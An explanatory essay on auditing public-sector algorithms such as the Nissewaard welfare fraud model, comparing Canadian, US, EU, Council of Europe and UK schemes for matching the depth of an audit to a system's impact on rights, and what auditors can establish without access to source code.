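# Auditing public-sector AI in proportion to its impact on rights, without unrestricted access to source code

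## What an audit examines, and why source code is often withheld

Public institutions use software to help decide who receives a benefit, whose file a fraud investigator opens, whether a face matches a photograph and which jobseekers get support. Some of these programs follow rules that people wrote out in full. Others are what most people now call artificial intelligence (AI), models that have learned patterns from past cases. In an audit of either kind, someone who did not build the system examines it against stated criteria and reaches findings. Auditors often have to work without the source code, the program's human-readable instructions, because the institution or its supplier will not hand it over or does not have it. They should examine a system more closely the more it can affect people's rights, but how much they can establish without the code depends on what else they can get access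 to.

Nissewaard, a Dutch municipality near Rotterdam, had about 2,300 people on social assistance in 2020. Its enforcement officers used to review nearly all of their files every year, spending about three hours on each. From about 2018, an Amsterdam company, Totta Data Lab, scored the recipients for fraud risk instead. *DPIA Data analyse opsporing misbruik en fraude Participatiewet* (Buis, Schipper and Slavenburg, 2020), the municipality's own privacy risk assessment, describes the quarterly process. An administrator extracted data from the benefits system and the fraud register, including date of birth, sex, household type, children and earlier investigations, removed names and addresses, and sent the file to Totta. The company ran its model and returned a score between 0 and 1 for each client, along with the database fields that contributed to the score and each field's share. An official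 then selected the clients with the ten highest scores for investigation.

In August 2020, the municipality's data protection officer concluded in Gemeente Nissewaard's *De FG over gebruik algoritmen* that the scheme met the requirements. The officer added that an ethics review by the Utrecht Data School had recommended no changes, a first among more than thirty public bodies. The municipality then had the research institute TNO examine the algorithm. TNO concluded that it was hard to check whether Totta met the rules on substance, procedure and transparency, and that the program gave different outcomes for the same input. A state secretary reported both conclusions to parliament in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Van Kent (SP)* (2021). By then Nissewaard had decided to drop the system.

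### What an auditor can ask for

An auditor who arrives at a welfare office like this one could ask for eight things.

| Item | What it is | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The instructions that prepare the data, train the model and compute the score | Does the program do what its specification requires? |
| Model weights | The numbers a model has learned from data; in a decision tree, the cut-off points | Which facts about a person raise the score, and by how much? |
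| Training data | The past cases the model learned from, each with a label such as "fraud" | Could old errors or prejudices have passed into the model? |
| Settings | Choices people make around the model: thresholds, quotas, how often to retrain | How many people does a score affect, and who chose that number? |
| Documents | Contracts, manuals, test reports, impact assessments | What did the institution know, intend and approve? |
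| Decision logs | Automatic records of what the system received, which version ran and what it returned | What happened in this person's case on that day? |
| Case records | The institution's files on what officials decided and what followed | Who bore the consequences, and was the decision right? |
| Permission to run queries | The chance to submit inputs and see outputs | How does the output move when one fact changes, or none? |

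An auditor who has only the last of these has black-box access. White-box access means being able to see the system's internals, such as code, weights or intermediate calculations.

TNO's second finding shows how the items work together. An auditor can discover that a program gives different answers to the same input by submitting the same file twice. Explaining the fault requires more evidence, and the state secretary gave no cause. One ordinary explanation would be randomness in training. A random forest, a technique Totta used, builds hundreds of decision trees from random samples of the data, so a second training run produces a slightly different model unless the programmer fixes the starting point of the random draw. The code and settings would confirm or exclude that. Another possibility is that the model had changed between runs. Totta Data Lab's *Technische documentatie voorspelmodel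 bijstandsfraude* (2020) describes a blend of 60% random forest and 40% a technique called MARSplines, but elsewhere names a different method, Rulefit, as the choice since 2020. A reader cannot be sure which of them scored people in a given quarter, but a log of versions would show this.

Nissewaard's retention rules would have made such a reconstruction difficult. Totta deleted its copy after returning the results, and the municipality kept scores only for the people it investigated. The investigation reports had to stay in the archive for twenty years, so an auditor could have learned what happened to the people the model selected but very little about everyone else.

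Training data matter because a model reproduces the patterns in them. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, describes a British medical school that in the 1980s trained a program on its earlier admission decisions. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, as the earlier selectors apparently had. Nissewaard started with better data, because its officers had been checking about 90% of recipients a year and the early labels covered nearly everyone. After the switch, new labels came from tip-offs and from the ten files a quarter that the model ranked highest. Totta presents adding these results as a protection against bias. That seems doubtful, because data drawn mainly from people the model has already selected contain little information about those it missed.

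Settings get less attention than code and can matter more. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, found that a third of British local councils at one time used private firms' software to score housing benefit and council tax claims. It also found that the Department for Work and Pensions set targets for the software to rate 25% of claims as medium risk and 20% as high. Under quotas like these, the software marks 45% of claimants for extra suspicion whether fraud is common or rare, and examining the model's weights would not reveal this.

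### Audits and their neighbours

Criteria distinguish an audit from an inspection. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, define AI auditing as systematic evaluation against criteria fixed in advance. Those criteria are often missing. Four British regulators warned in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's *Auditing algorithms* (2022) that an audit without commonly agreed standards "cannot provide assurance, only advice". The gap is narrowing for public-sector profiling algorithms. The Dutch standards body NEN has published a guideline on their fairness, according to TNO's *Fair profiling with algorithms* (2026).

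The regulators distinguish three depths of audit. A governance audit checks whether an organisation has the right policies and has followed them. An empirical audit measures a system's effects from its inputs and outputs. A technical audit examines the system's data, code and method. The regulators suggest starting with an empirical audit, because it can show that something is wrong, though generally not why.

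An impact assessment is the institution's own estimate, usually made before a system goes into use, of how it could affect people. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Examining the Black Box* assigns that work to the system's creators or commissioners. The assessment in Nissewaard shows why it cannot replace an audit. Buis, Schipper and Slavenburg, who wrote it, were all municipal staff. They admitted that a non-expert could hardly judge how many people's data the analysis needed, and accepted the existing number because the technical documentation looked careful. An auditor would have tested what they took on trust. They also chose not to consult benefit recipients, since the subject was fraud. The assessment still has value, because much of what outsiders know about the system comes from it.

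Certification is a formal declaration that a system meets a standard. It requires both a standard and an approved certifier, and it can quickly become outdated because developers retrain some models weekly or even daily. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum points out that earlier performance figures may no longer hold after retraining.

Performance testing measures only how well a system does its job. *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative for the financial year ending March 2022* (2021), a circular for British local authorities, reports a typical result, in which 64% of the high-risk cases that officials reviewed led to a change in entitlement, compared with 22% of the medium-risk cases. In Totta's own tests, an average of six of the ten people with the highest scores had a recorded irregularity. Such results are good evidence that a score beats chance, but they don't show whether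 the mistaken selections fall more heavily on one group than another, or whether the institution may lawfully use the data.

### Who audits public bodies

National audit offices already audit government algorithms. The Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine in *Algoritmes getoetst* and found that six did not meet its assessment framework. Data protection authorities and other regulators can also investigate, and some can demand data and code. Institutions also hire experts, as Nissewaard hired TNO. Cen and Alur call a hired auditor "external" and use "third-party" only for an auditor the audited organisation does not employ. This distinction matters because a hired auditor's contract typically fixes the scope of the work.

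Journalists and civil society groups can investigate without being invited, but they usually get the least access. In 2021, the Dutch broadcaster NOS and its regional partners identified at least 25 municipalities that profiled residents, including Nissewaard, according to NL Times' *At least 25 Dutch municipalities using algorithms to profile residents* (2021). *AVG Onderzoek* (2025), by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, examined whether the ten largest Dutch municipalities complied with data protection law when they used algorithms.

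### What the code contains in different kinds of system

Source code is more useful for auditing some kinds of program than others. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts the systems governments use into five types.

In hand-coded systems, people write the decision rules. Florida, Texas and California use such systems to determine eligibility for benefits, and the systems' failures typically came from wrongly coded rules or from software that distorted policy. Because the code is the decision rule, a reader can find such errors by comparing it with the statute. But the rule's effect also depends on the data. A rule that refuses a benefit after more than six months of continuous unemployment looks neutral, yet it may disadvantage women who have taken maternity leave.

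Glass-box systems learn their rules from data, but experts can still read the result. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect with a logistic regression, a statistical model of this general form:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ))

Each x is a fact about the family, and each b is a weight learned from past records. The source code needs to contain only the formula and the list of facts, so an auditor with the code alone would know which facts are used but not how much each one counts. An auditor who also has the weights can see which facts raise a score, although a regression with thousands of variables is too large for anyone to keep in mind.

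Even experts cannot usefully read the learned part of a black-box system, such as a neural network or random forest. Nissewaard's data protection officer described a system with 500 decision trees and more than a billion combinations of behaviour. An auditor could follow one person through all 500 trees, but would struggle to work out from that how the system treats a group such as young parents. Amazon's abandoned CV-screening tool marked down applications that alluded to women's colleges or sports, though it contained no single rule for doing so. Auditors therefore rely largely on testing how these systems behave.

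With general-purpose systems, such as the large language models behind chatbots, most of the evidence is outside the institution. A provider trains the model for broad use, and the public body often reaches it over the internet. New York City's MyCity chatbot, which ran on outside models, wrongly told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. The source code a city holds for a service like this may amount to some written instructions and a call to the provider's server. Reading that code would not predict the mistake about tips, but test questions on employment law could have caught it. Agentic systems, the fifth type, take actions over many steps, and Rystrøm and colleagues argue that overseers must monitor them while they run.

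Source code is useful in an audit, but it is not always necessary and is not sufficient on its own. Institutions give several reasons for withholding it.

### Reasons for secrecy, and replies

Claims of trade secrecy are most common when government buys its software. When people ask how a program reached a decision about them, American agencies frequently reply that the information is proprietary, according to *Access to Algorithms* (Bloch-Wehba, 2020). The best answer is that much of this secrecy exists because a public body signed a contract with sweeping protections for the vendor, when it could have bought on other terms. American courts have also held repeatedly that due process requires public standards that people can find out and use to challenge a decision, and litigants have obtained key information about automated methods through such due process claims. But in *State v. Loomis*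 (2016), Wisconsin's highest court refused a defendant access to a proprietary algorithm used at sentencing.

Security is another concern, because opening up a system and its data creates new ways for attackers to get in or for information to leak. The risk grows with the number of copies and readers, but an institution can control both. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites a British proposal to let a regulator give independent experts secure access to online platforms' data, and a welfare office could arrange similar access to its code.

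Nissewaard's main argument against publication, as Buis and colleagues put it, was that recipients who knew all the features the model looked for could adjust their behaviour, making fraud harder to detect. This has some force for features that people control, but none for age, and the municipality itself published a sample pattern: a recipient under 51 whose benefit began after the age of 29, with several missed appointments and more than three signals of vehicle ownership. More importantly, the argument applies only to publication, because an auditor bound to confidentiality would not pass the features on to recipients.

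Privacy is a reason to protect training data, logs and case records much more than code, which rarely needs to contain personal data. The concern is serious because the data and records include family circumstances and suspicions of fraud. Yet every quarter Nissewaard sent a private company data on about 2,300 recipients and their households, using client numbers that officials could trace to each person. An institution that can share such data with a supplier will find it hard to justify refusing an auditor one-time access.

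The last reason is that the public body never received the code. Zuiderveen Borgesius observes that an organisation deploying AI rarely makes all the important choices about it, and Nissewaard's scores came from an application on Totta's side. Even so, the state secretary told parliament that the municipal executive remained legally responsible for the processing, and a body with that responsibility should secure the means to inspect a system before signing the contract. This advice comes too late for existing contracts and is weakest for general-purpose models, where a single municipality has little bargaining power over the provider.

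All but the last of these reasons are objections to publishing code or letting copies circulate. They are compatible with conditional access, in which an institution or supplier shows code for one specific audit, once stated conditions are met, and under a duty of confidentiality. The auditor might read it on the supplier's premises, or see only the part that computes the score. An audit can therefore include some reading of code without unrestricted access to it. However, this arrangement mostly helps formally appointed auditors. Public Law Project (2024), in a legal letter on behalf of the Work Rights Centre, complained that the Department for Work and Pensions had generally refused freedom of information requests about its automation, and had heavily redacted most of what it did release.

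## How impact on rights decides how deep an audit goes

Auditors cannot examine every government system closely, so someone has to choose which ones to prioritize. Governments that have written rules for this mostly start from proportionality, the idea that checks on a system should grow with the harm it could do to people. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the rulebook for Canadian federal departments, rests on a principle of administrative law that is older than the software. Under that principle, the fairness that officials owe a person increases with the significance of the decision and its effect on that person's rights and interests. Someone facing deportation can expect a fuller hearing than someone disputing a parking permit. Proportionate auditing applies the same reasoning to a whole system rather than a single hearing.

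The four properties of a possible harm that matter most are how badly a wrong output would affect the person concerned, whether the harm can be undone, how long it lasts, and how many people are exposed. Canada defines its impact levels by severity, reversibility and duration. Level I decisions often have reversible, brief effects, while Level IV decisions often have irreversible, perpetual ones. The number of people exposed is mainly a reason to review an assessment more often.

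These properties can conflict. Nissewaard's fraud model sent only about forty people a year to investigators, but a fraud investigation is intrusive and can end with someone losing the income they live on. Averaging severity and headcount would give the system a middling level, which seems wrong because rights belong to individuals, and wrongly losing a benefit is just as serious for a person when few others are affected. It makes more sense to let large numbers raise a system's level and never let small numbers lower it.

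Reversibility is also hard to judge. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines a system that the Canadian immigration department uses to sort visitor visa applications by risk. It compares the department's published assessment of the system with what applicants wrote about the process on Reddit. For applicants, waiting and uncertainty were consequences in their own right, and the assessment did not adequately capture them. A department might record a refusal as reversible because the person can apply again, but if they were travelling to a funeral, a visa granted after it is of little use to them.

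### Canada's score, step by step

Canada uses a numerical score to set requirements for automated decision systems in proportion to their impact. All new federal systems of this kind have had to comply with the Directive on Automated Decision-Making since April 2020. A department first decides whether its system is in scope, meaning it makes or supports an administrative decision, or a related assessment, about a client. If so, the department fills in the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire, at the start of the design phase. It does so again before launch, to check that the answers match the system it built, and publishes the final result. Significant changes to a system require a new assessment, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

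The October 2025 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | What the questions cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Reasons for automating, groups served, legal authority |
| System | 9 | 17 | Capabilities, who developed it, who is accountable |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Whether it can explain its outputs, whether it keeps learning |
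| Decision | 1 | 8 | The kind of administrative decision involved |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Rights, dignity, health, economic interests, reversibility, duration |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Personal information, security classification, accuracy |

The points add up to the raw impact score. A further 41 questions concern mitigation and carry up to 75 points, 10 for consulting people and 65 for measures such as audit trails, data quality checks, privacy safeguards and a way to challenge decisions. These points do not reduce the raw score one by one. A department that earns at least 80% of them (60 points) gets a single deduction of 15%:

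current score = raw score, if mitigation is below 80% of the maximum

current score = 0.85 × raw score, if mitigation is 80% or more

A department with 59 mitigation points therefore gets the same treatment as one with none. The impact level depends on the current score as a percentage of 169: up to 25% is Level I, 26% to 50% is Level II, 51% to 75% is Level III, and above 75% is Level IV.

Suppose a department plans a system that picks benefit claimants for investigation. The department's answers add up to a raw score of 130, and its reported safeguards earn 62 mitigation points.

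| | Without the deduction | With the deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Current score | 130 | 110.5 |
| Share of 169 points | 76.9% | 65.4% |
| Impact level | IV | III |
| Peer review | At least two independent reports | One report |
| Approval to operate (2023 directive) | Treasury Board | Deputy head |

The last row may matter as much as the peer review. The Treasury Board is a committee of ministers, whereas a deputy head runs the department that wants the system, so approval moves inside that department. A human must make the final decision at both levels. The government amended the directive in June 2025, partly to strengthen senior officials' accountability, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

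This example is one of many. With the deduction, a system needs a raw score of about 151, or 89%, to stay at Level IV. Raw scores from 129 to 150, more than half of the Level IV range, all drop to Level III.

One argument for the deduction is that it gives departments a reason to consult people and build in appeals before launch. Those measures probably make harm less likely, but they mostly don't make it less severe. A person who wrongly loses a benefit loses the same amount whether or not the department held consultations. Worse, the mitigation points come from the department's own answers, and a high total removes one of the two independent reports that would have tested those answers. The Secretariat is stricter about the measures that the directive imposes after scoring, because carrying them out does not change a project's level. It could be similarly strict about the questionnaire's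 mitigation answers by treating them as claims for reviewers to verify.

The Secretariat instructs departments to select the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question. If the department in the example could not answer questions worth four of its 130 points, its raw score would be 126, or 74.6%, which is Level III without any credit for mitigation. The departments most likely to be in this position are those that bought a system and never learned much about how its supplier built it. The rule therefore favours the systems that institutions understand least, although an unknown answer to a mitigation question earns no credit, which partly offsets this. The rule is understandable at the design stage, when much is still undecided. Before launch, though, it would be better to score unknown risks at the maximum, if only because that would give departments a reason to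 find out.

The weighting can also understate a grave effect on rights when a system's data risks are modest. Data questions carry more points than impact questions, and the impact area accounts for only 31% of the total. A system with full marks for impact and decision type and none elsewhere would score 60 points, or 35.5%, and be placed in Level II. One with no points in those two areas and full marks in the rest would score 109, or 64.5%, and be placed in Level III. No real system would look like either of these, since serious decisions usually involve sensitive data, but a department that treats "Level II" as a measure of the effect on people's rights may still be misled.

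### What a higher level adds

In the Canadian scheme, peer review comes closest to an audit. Level I systems get no peer review. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires at least one expert at Levels II and III and at least two at Level IV, each with at least five years of relevant work experience or, if the department agrees, a combination of education and experience. The guide suggests allowing one to three months. Reviewers should receive almost the same documents at every level, including source code, and the checklist is also almost the same. The government's right to inspect proprietary code does not depend on the level.

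A higher level can therefore require more reviewers, but they do much the same work. The review requirements are the same at Levels II and III, although the directive begins to require a human decision at Level III, where impact rises from "moderate" to "high". Under the 2023 text, departments at any of the three upper levels could publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts.

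All of this happens before launch. Departments must also monitor outcomes once a system is running, but the Secretariat lists monitoring among the baseline duties, which are the same at every level. This seems like a missed opportunity, because many of the harms that justify a high level appear only when a system is in use. In Nissewaard, TNO found the inconsistent outputs only after earlier reviews had cleared the system.

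### Schemes that switch duties on or off

The United States separates "high-impact" federal AI from the rest. The rule comes from memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), issued by the director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must apply seven minimum practices to such AI: testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring, operator training, human oversight, a route to appeal, and a way for users and the public to give feedback. They must stop using any system that cannot meet these requirements.

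An agency that lacks the source code, model or data must still test the system. In OMB's guidance, Vought tells such agencies to query the service and observe the outputs, or to give the vendor evaluation data and obtain the results. OMB therefore accepts black-box testing as a minimum for any high-impact system, however serious its effects.

Vought also writes that risk management should be proportionate to the anticipated risk, but the memo sets only two levels. It requires all seven practices for high-impact AI and makes them optional for all other AI. The Department of Labor's only high-impact use, a tool that removes personal details from text, is therefore subject to the same list of practices as the AI that helps the Department of Veterans Affairs review breast exams.

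Whether a fraud model meets the "principal basis" test depends on which decision the agency considers. In a scheme like Nissewaard's, the score is clearly the main reason an official opens an investigation, but arguably not the main reason someone later loses a benefit, since that decision rests on what the investigator found. An agency that looks only at the final decision could therefore conclude that its model is not high-impact. Canada's definition makes that conclusion harder to justify, because it covers technology that merely assists an official's judgement.

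The American definition of AI also excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, such as hand-coded eligibility programs. But a wrongly coded rule can deprive as many people of a benefit as a badly trained model can. If scrutiny is meant to match impact on rights, it should not depend on how a system was programmed.

The European Union's AI Act lists certain uses as high-risk, including deciding who is eligible for public benefits, selecting job applicants, and several uses in policing and migration. A provider may argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but not if the system profiles people. For high-risk systems, Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. They must describe whom the system could affect, what harm it could do, how people will oversee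 it, and what happens if something goes wrong. The article does not set a scoring system or require an outside reviewer.

The Act varies the depth of outside checking in one place. Most providers of listed systems assess their own compliance, but an independent body must assess some biometric systems. Otherwise, broadly the same duties apply to a benefits model that affects a hundred people and one that affects a million.

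How Article 27 fits with national methods is still unsettled. Dutch public bodies had already been testing their own Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA). The Government of the Netherlands' *FRAIA pilot report* (2024) recommended exploring whether and how to align it with Article 27, and clarifying how it relates to the other assessments that officials must complete. The report also proposed streamlining the work when several municipalities use the same algorithm. This would help auditors too, because one team could examine the shared model thoroughly while local auditors concentrated on thresholds and on what officials do with the scores.

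The dates on which the Act's rules apply have moved, so an auditor who wants to hold a public body to Article 27 should take the date from the amended Act, not from guidance written in 2024 or 2025. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. A text before the French Sénat sets out the original timetable, under which the duties for listed high-risk uses were to apply by 2 August 2026 and all of the rules a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 at the latest. Parliament adopted its position on the amending regulation on 16 June 2026 (European Parliament, *Simplification de la mise en œuvre des règles harmonisées concernant l'intelligence artificielle*, 2026).

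### Schemes that leave the depth to judgement

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a method called HUDERIA. Its *Lignes directrices politiques européennes relatives aux discriminations induites par l'IA* describe HUDERIA as a way to assess the risks and impacts of AI systems from the standpoint of human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Assessors consider how serious a harm would be, how many people it would affect, whether it could be reversed and how probable it is. They then put more work into the systems that appear riskier. This is more proportionate than sorting systems into yes-or-no categories. But HUDERIA is guidance and does not specify which kind of audit each result requires, so two conscientious teams could assess the same system and choose different depths of audit.

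Britain's newest scheme, the UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, published on 8 September 2026, gives institutions still more freedom. A project team lists everything that could go wrong, rates each risk from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and impact, and multiplies the two ratings to get a risk score. The team compares this score with the organisation's "risk appetite", the amount of risk its leaders are willing to take, and then avoids, limits, transfers or accepts the risk.

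Multiplying impact by likelihood can rank a minor outcome above a catastrophic one, which is a problem for rights. A catastrophic outcome with a likelihood below 5% scores 5 × 1 = 5, while a fairly minor one with a likelihood of 20% to 50% scores 2 × 3 = 6. This ordering may be reasonable for a department that wants to spend its budget sensibly, but it is less so for the person who suffers the rare catastrophe and had no say in how much risk the department would accept. The toolkit also defines risk in terms of events that affect "your objectives", meaning those of the organisation. Fairness and the ability to contest a decision are among its nine categories of risk, so a careful team would consider them, but a team that didn't care much could accept the risk and still follow the method.

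No score in the toolkit triggers an outside audit. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, point out that the toolkit recommends testing by people independent of the project team and logging that makes a system auditable, but does not specify how independent the testers must be or how much a log proves.

| Scheme | Who classifies | Classes | What changes with higher impact |
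|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | The department | Four levels | Number of outside reviewers (0, 1, 1, 2), approval, training, human decision |
| US memo M-25-21 | The agency | High-impact or not | Seven practices switch on together |
| EU AI Act | The law's list, then the provider | High-risk or not | Duties switch on together; outside assessment for some biometric systems |
| HUDERIA | The assessing body | No fixed classes | Effort, as the assessors judge |
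| UK toolkit | The project team | A score of 1 to 25 for each risk | Treatment, according to the organisation's appetite |

Only Canada has a general rule under which greater impact leads to more outside review, and that rule has three levels of review. An on-off scheme is still useful because officials can understand it, the public can check whether a system is on the list, and a small agency doesn't need an expert in scoring. Its drawback is that a single label decides how a system is treated, so an agency has a strong incentive to change the label.

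### Classification in practice

American agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the minimum practices or stop using the systems concerned. The federal technology news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes some compliance. Veterans Affairs filled in the required information for 90 deployed high-impact uses and either retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment. Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. If those accounts are right, the deadline made agencies withdraw systems, which most AI guidance does not do.

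Other agencies had gaps in their records. NASA told FedScoop that its single high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that the independent review was incomplete. The State Department gave no information about an appeal process for its two remaining high-impact uses. The General Services Administration published an inventory without risk levels, so nobody outside the agency could tell which of its systems the rules covered.

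Some agencies relabeled systems from high-impact to not high-impact, which freed them from the minimum practices. The Environmental Protection Agency relabeled an AI-powered records management system, and the Department of Energy relabeled two uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365. These changes may well have been correct. An office assistant that drafts emails is hardly a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights, and an earlier official may have been too cautious. But the new labels appeared in inventories published around the deadline, when a high-impact label had become burdensome, and an outsider cannot tell a correction from an evasion without the reasoning behind it. The memo does require agencies to publish a summary when they decide that a system in a presumed high-impact category does not meet the definition. These summaries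 would help if agencies published them consistently and in enough detail.

In the most worrying cases, agencies classified the system correctly, but a correct classification does little for the people affected if the checks do not follow. The Department of Homeland Security classed Mobile Fortify, an app agents use to photograph people and confirm their identity by searching a database, as high-impact. When FedScoop published its report, the department had posted no updated inventory, and neither had the departments of Justice, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services. Homeland Security had been working through a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, which explains some of the delay, but agencies had known about the deadline for a year, and the previous administration had introduced similar practices in March 2024.

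Canada's record is harder to interpret. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) counted 22 published assessments more than five years after the directive took effect, nearly half of them from the immigration department. The government released a register of AI systems in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, from 42 departments and agencies, and found that 86% of the systems were for internal use.

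The gap between 22 and 409 does not show that departments ignore the directive, because the two counts are more than a year apart, the register includes early projects, and many of its systems have nothing to do with decisions about individuals. But an "internal" system can still do harm. Only officials operate a tool that sorts visa applications, for example, yet it affects every applicant. As the study describes them, the register's fields include users, vendors, data sources and capabilities, but not impact level, so anyone who wanted to know which of the 409 systems should have a published assessment would have to work it out system by system.

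Departments can also dispute how a system should be classified. Canadian immigration officers have used a tool called Chinook since 2018 to condense visa files into simplified views. Lawyers worried that officers were relying on the summaries instead of reading full applications. The immigration department says Chinook is based on Microsoft Excel, is not AI and makes no decisions. But the directive covers technology that assists judgement, so a tool can be in scope even if it isn't AI.

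### When the institution sets its own level

In most of these schemes, the body that wants to use a system, or the company that supplies it, has a large say in how much scrutiny the system receives. One could object that this defeats the purpose, because these organisations have the most reason to choose a low classification. A high one brings work, delay and the chance of an embarrassing report, all of which a low one avoids. As a result, the systems that most need an audit may not get one.

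The American arrangement makes this unnecessarily worse. An agency's chief AI officer keeps the records of decisions that a system presumed to be high-impact is not, and may overrule those decisions. The officer can also waive the minimum practices and certify pilot programmes, which are exempt from them. Yet the memo also makes the officer responsible for championing the agency's AI goals. A conscientious officer can do both jobs, but that is a lot to ask of one person.

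How often institutions classify systems too low is unclear. A changed label does not prove that a system was misclassified, and neither the American inventories nor the Canadian assessments provide an error rate. The Canadian evidence suggests carelessness at least as much as evasion. Benoit Deshaies, who helps oversee the questionnaire at the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, acknowledged to Kaye that the published assessments vary in quality. IT departments often ran the early ones without people who understood human rights or law. Departments do not have to work with the Secretariat's team, but Deshaies suggested that their assessments are sounder when they do.

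One remedy is to have an outsider check the level. Canadian peer reviewers must do this first, by comparing the department's answers with the available information. If the assessment needs correcting, they should stop until the department has dealt with the discrepancies, and they must state in their final report whether the level is right. This is the best safeguard in any of the schemes, but Level I systems get no peer review, so reviewers can't catch a system that a department has wrongly placed at Level I.

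The reviewers' independence also has limits. Ghanem and Al-Bander, writing mainly about audits of AI agents, grade independence in four steps: self-review, review by a second team in the same organisation, review by a separate organisation that the audited body pays, and review by an auditor appointed and paid by someone else, with enforceable rights of access. The independent reviewer under the American memo works inside the agency, which is the second step. A Canadian reviewer from a university would usually be on the third, because the department selects the reviewer and may pay for the work. The Canadian guide lists payment for a review as a possible conflict of interest. Neither country's scheme requires the fourth step, even at the highest level of impact.

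Publishing the answers is another remedy, and there is some evidence that it works. William Tao, an immigration lawyer in British Columbia, told Kaye about an unexpected document published with the assessment of a triage tool for youth work permits. The document analysed the tool's effects by gender and age, and it helped Tao and other lawyers discover that travel history, medical requests and country of origin influence how the department sorts applicants. Lawyers had asked for such documents before with little success. Publication can therefore help outsiders dispute a level if the answers are informative. However, much of the questionnaire consists of fixed options, which give critics little detail to challenge. Publication also does not help with systems that a department never put through the questionnaire.

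Random checks would reach the systems that the other remedies miss. An audit office could draw a random sample of the systems that institutions have put in the lowest class or left out of scope, and classify them afresh. The sample need not be large. If one in ten of these classifications were wrong, a sample of 30 systems would include at least one error with a probability of 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. If one in twenty were wrong, the probability would be 79%, and the office would need about 59 systems to reach 95%. These figures assume that the checkers recognise every error in the sample. A sample of this size would not measure the error rate precisely, but it would give every department a reason to expect that its classifications might be checked.

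The checkers would seldom need source code for this work. Questions about the algorithm carry only 15 of the Canadian questionnaire's 169 points. The other 154 come from questions about matters such as the decision, the data and the effects on people, most of which an auditor can examine through documents, case files and interviews. Departments should already have documentary evidence ready on request.

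An auditor can also test how easily a system's level would change by scoring it twice, first as the department did, then without the mitigation deduction and with every unknown risk at its maximum. If both scores fall in the same level, the classification is probably reliable enough to plan the audit. If the levels differ, as they would for the benefits system with 130 points, the auditor should plan for the higher one until the department supplies evidence for the lower one.

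## When the law gives auditors source code

Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators can obtain source code only as a last resort. These regulators are market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check whether AI systems comply with the Act. Article 74(13), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 74*, requires them to make a reasoned request and meet two conditions. First, the authority must need the code to assess whether a high-risk system meets the Act's technical requirements, such as those on accuracy, data quality and human oversight. Second, it must have exhausted tests, audits and checks based on the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient.

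Because of the word "or", an authority can meet the second condition without running every possible test, if it can show that testing will not answer the question. Even before that point, providers must give the authority full access to their documentation and to the data they used to train, validate and test the system, as far as its task requires. A 2019 EU regulation on product safety also lets authorities make unannounced inspections and reverse-engineer products, and Article 74 allows them to do both remotely.

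### A benefits system under Article 74

Suppose a regional agency buys a machine-learning system that scores applications for a housing allowance and refuses those with low scores. A tenants' group complains that the system rejects people who move often. The market surveillance authority obtains the provider's documentation, which states that the model does not use address history. The authority then tests the system with 1,000 pairs of invented applications that differ only in the number of previous addresses. The system refuses 90 of the applications with one address and 210 of those with five.

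These results do not clearly entitle the authority to the code. The provider could reply that the test has already shown the documentation to be wrong, so nobody needs the code to assess conformity. That is a fair reading of the first condition, which concerns whether a system complies and not why it fails. The authority could order the provider to correct the system and then repeat the test. A test that exposes a problem can therefore weaken a request for code, which is reasonable if the aim is to get the system fixed.

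The request would be stronger if the results were ambiguous. For example, the gap might appear in only some runs, the logs that the Act requires might be incomplete, and the documentation might not explain how the program fills in missing addresses. The authority could then name the requirement at issue, list the tests it has run and ask for the part of the code that prepares address data.

Even then, the code might not be enough to resolve the question without the model's weights. Article 74(13) mentions only source code, while Annex VII of the Act, which governs outside assessment before a system goes on sale, expressly gives assessors access to trained models and their parameters as a last resort. To get the weights, a market surveillance authority would probably have to rely on its general power under the 2019 regulation to demand technical information. That power should be sufficient,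 but a provider could dispute it.

A bigger gap is that the EU's power to access source code probably doesn't cover the systems where reading the code is most informative. The Act's recitals exclude programs that only execute rules written by people, and many benefits programs work this way.

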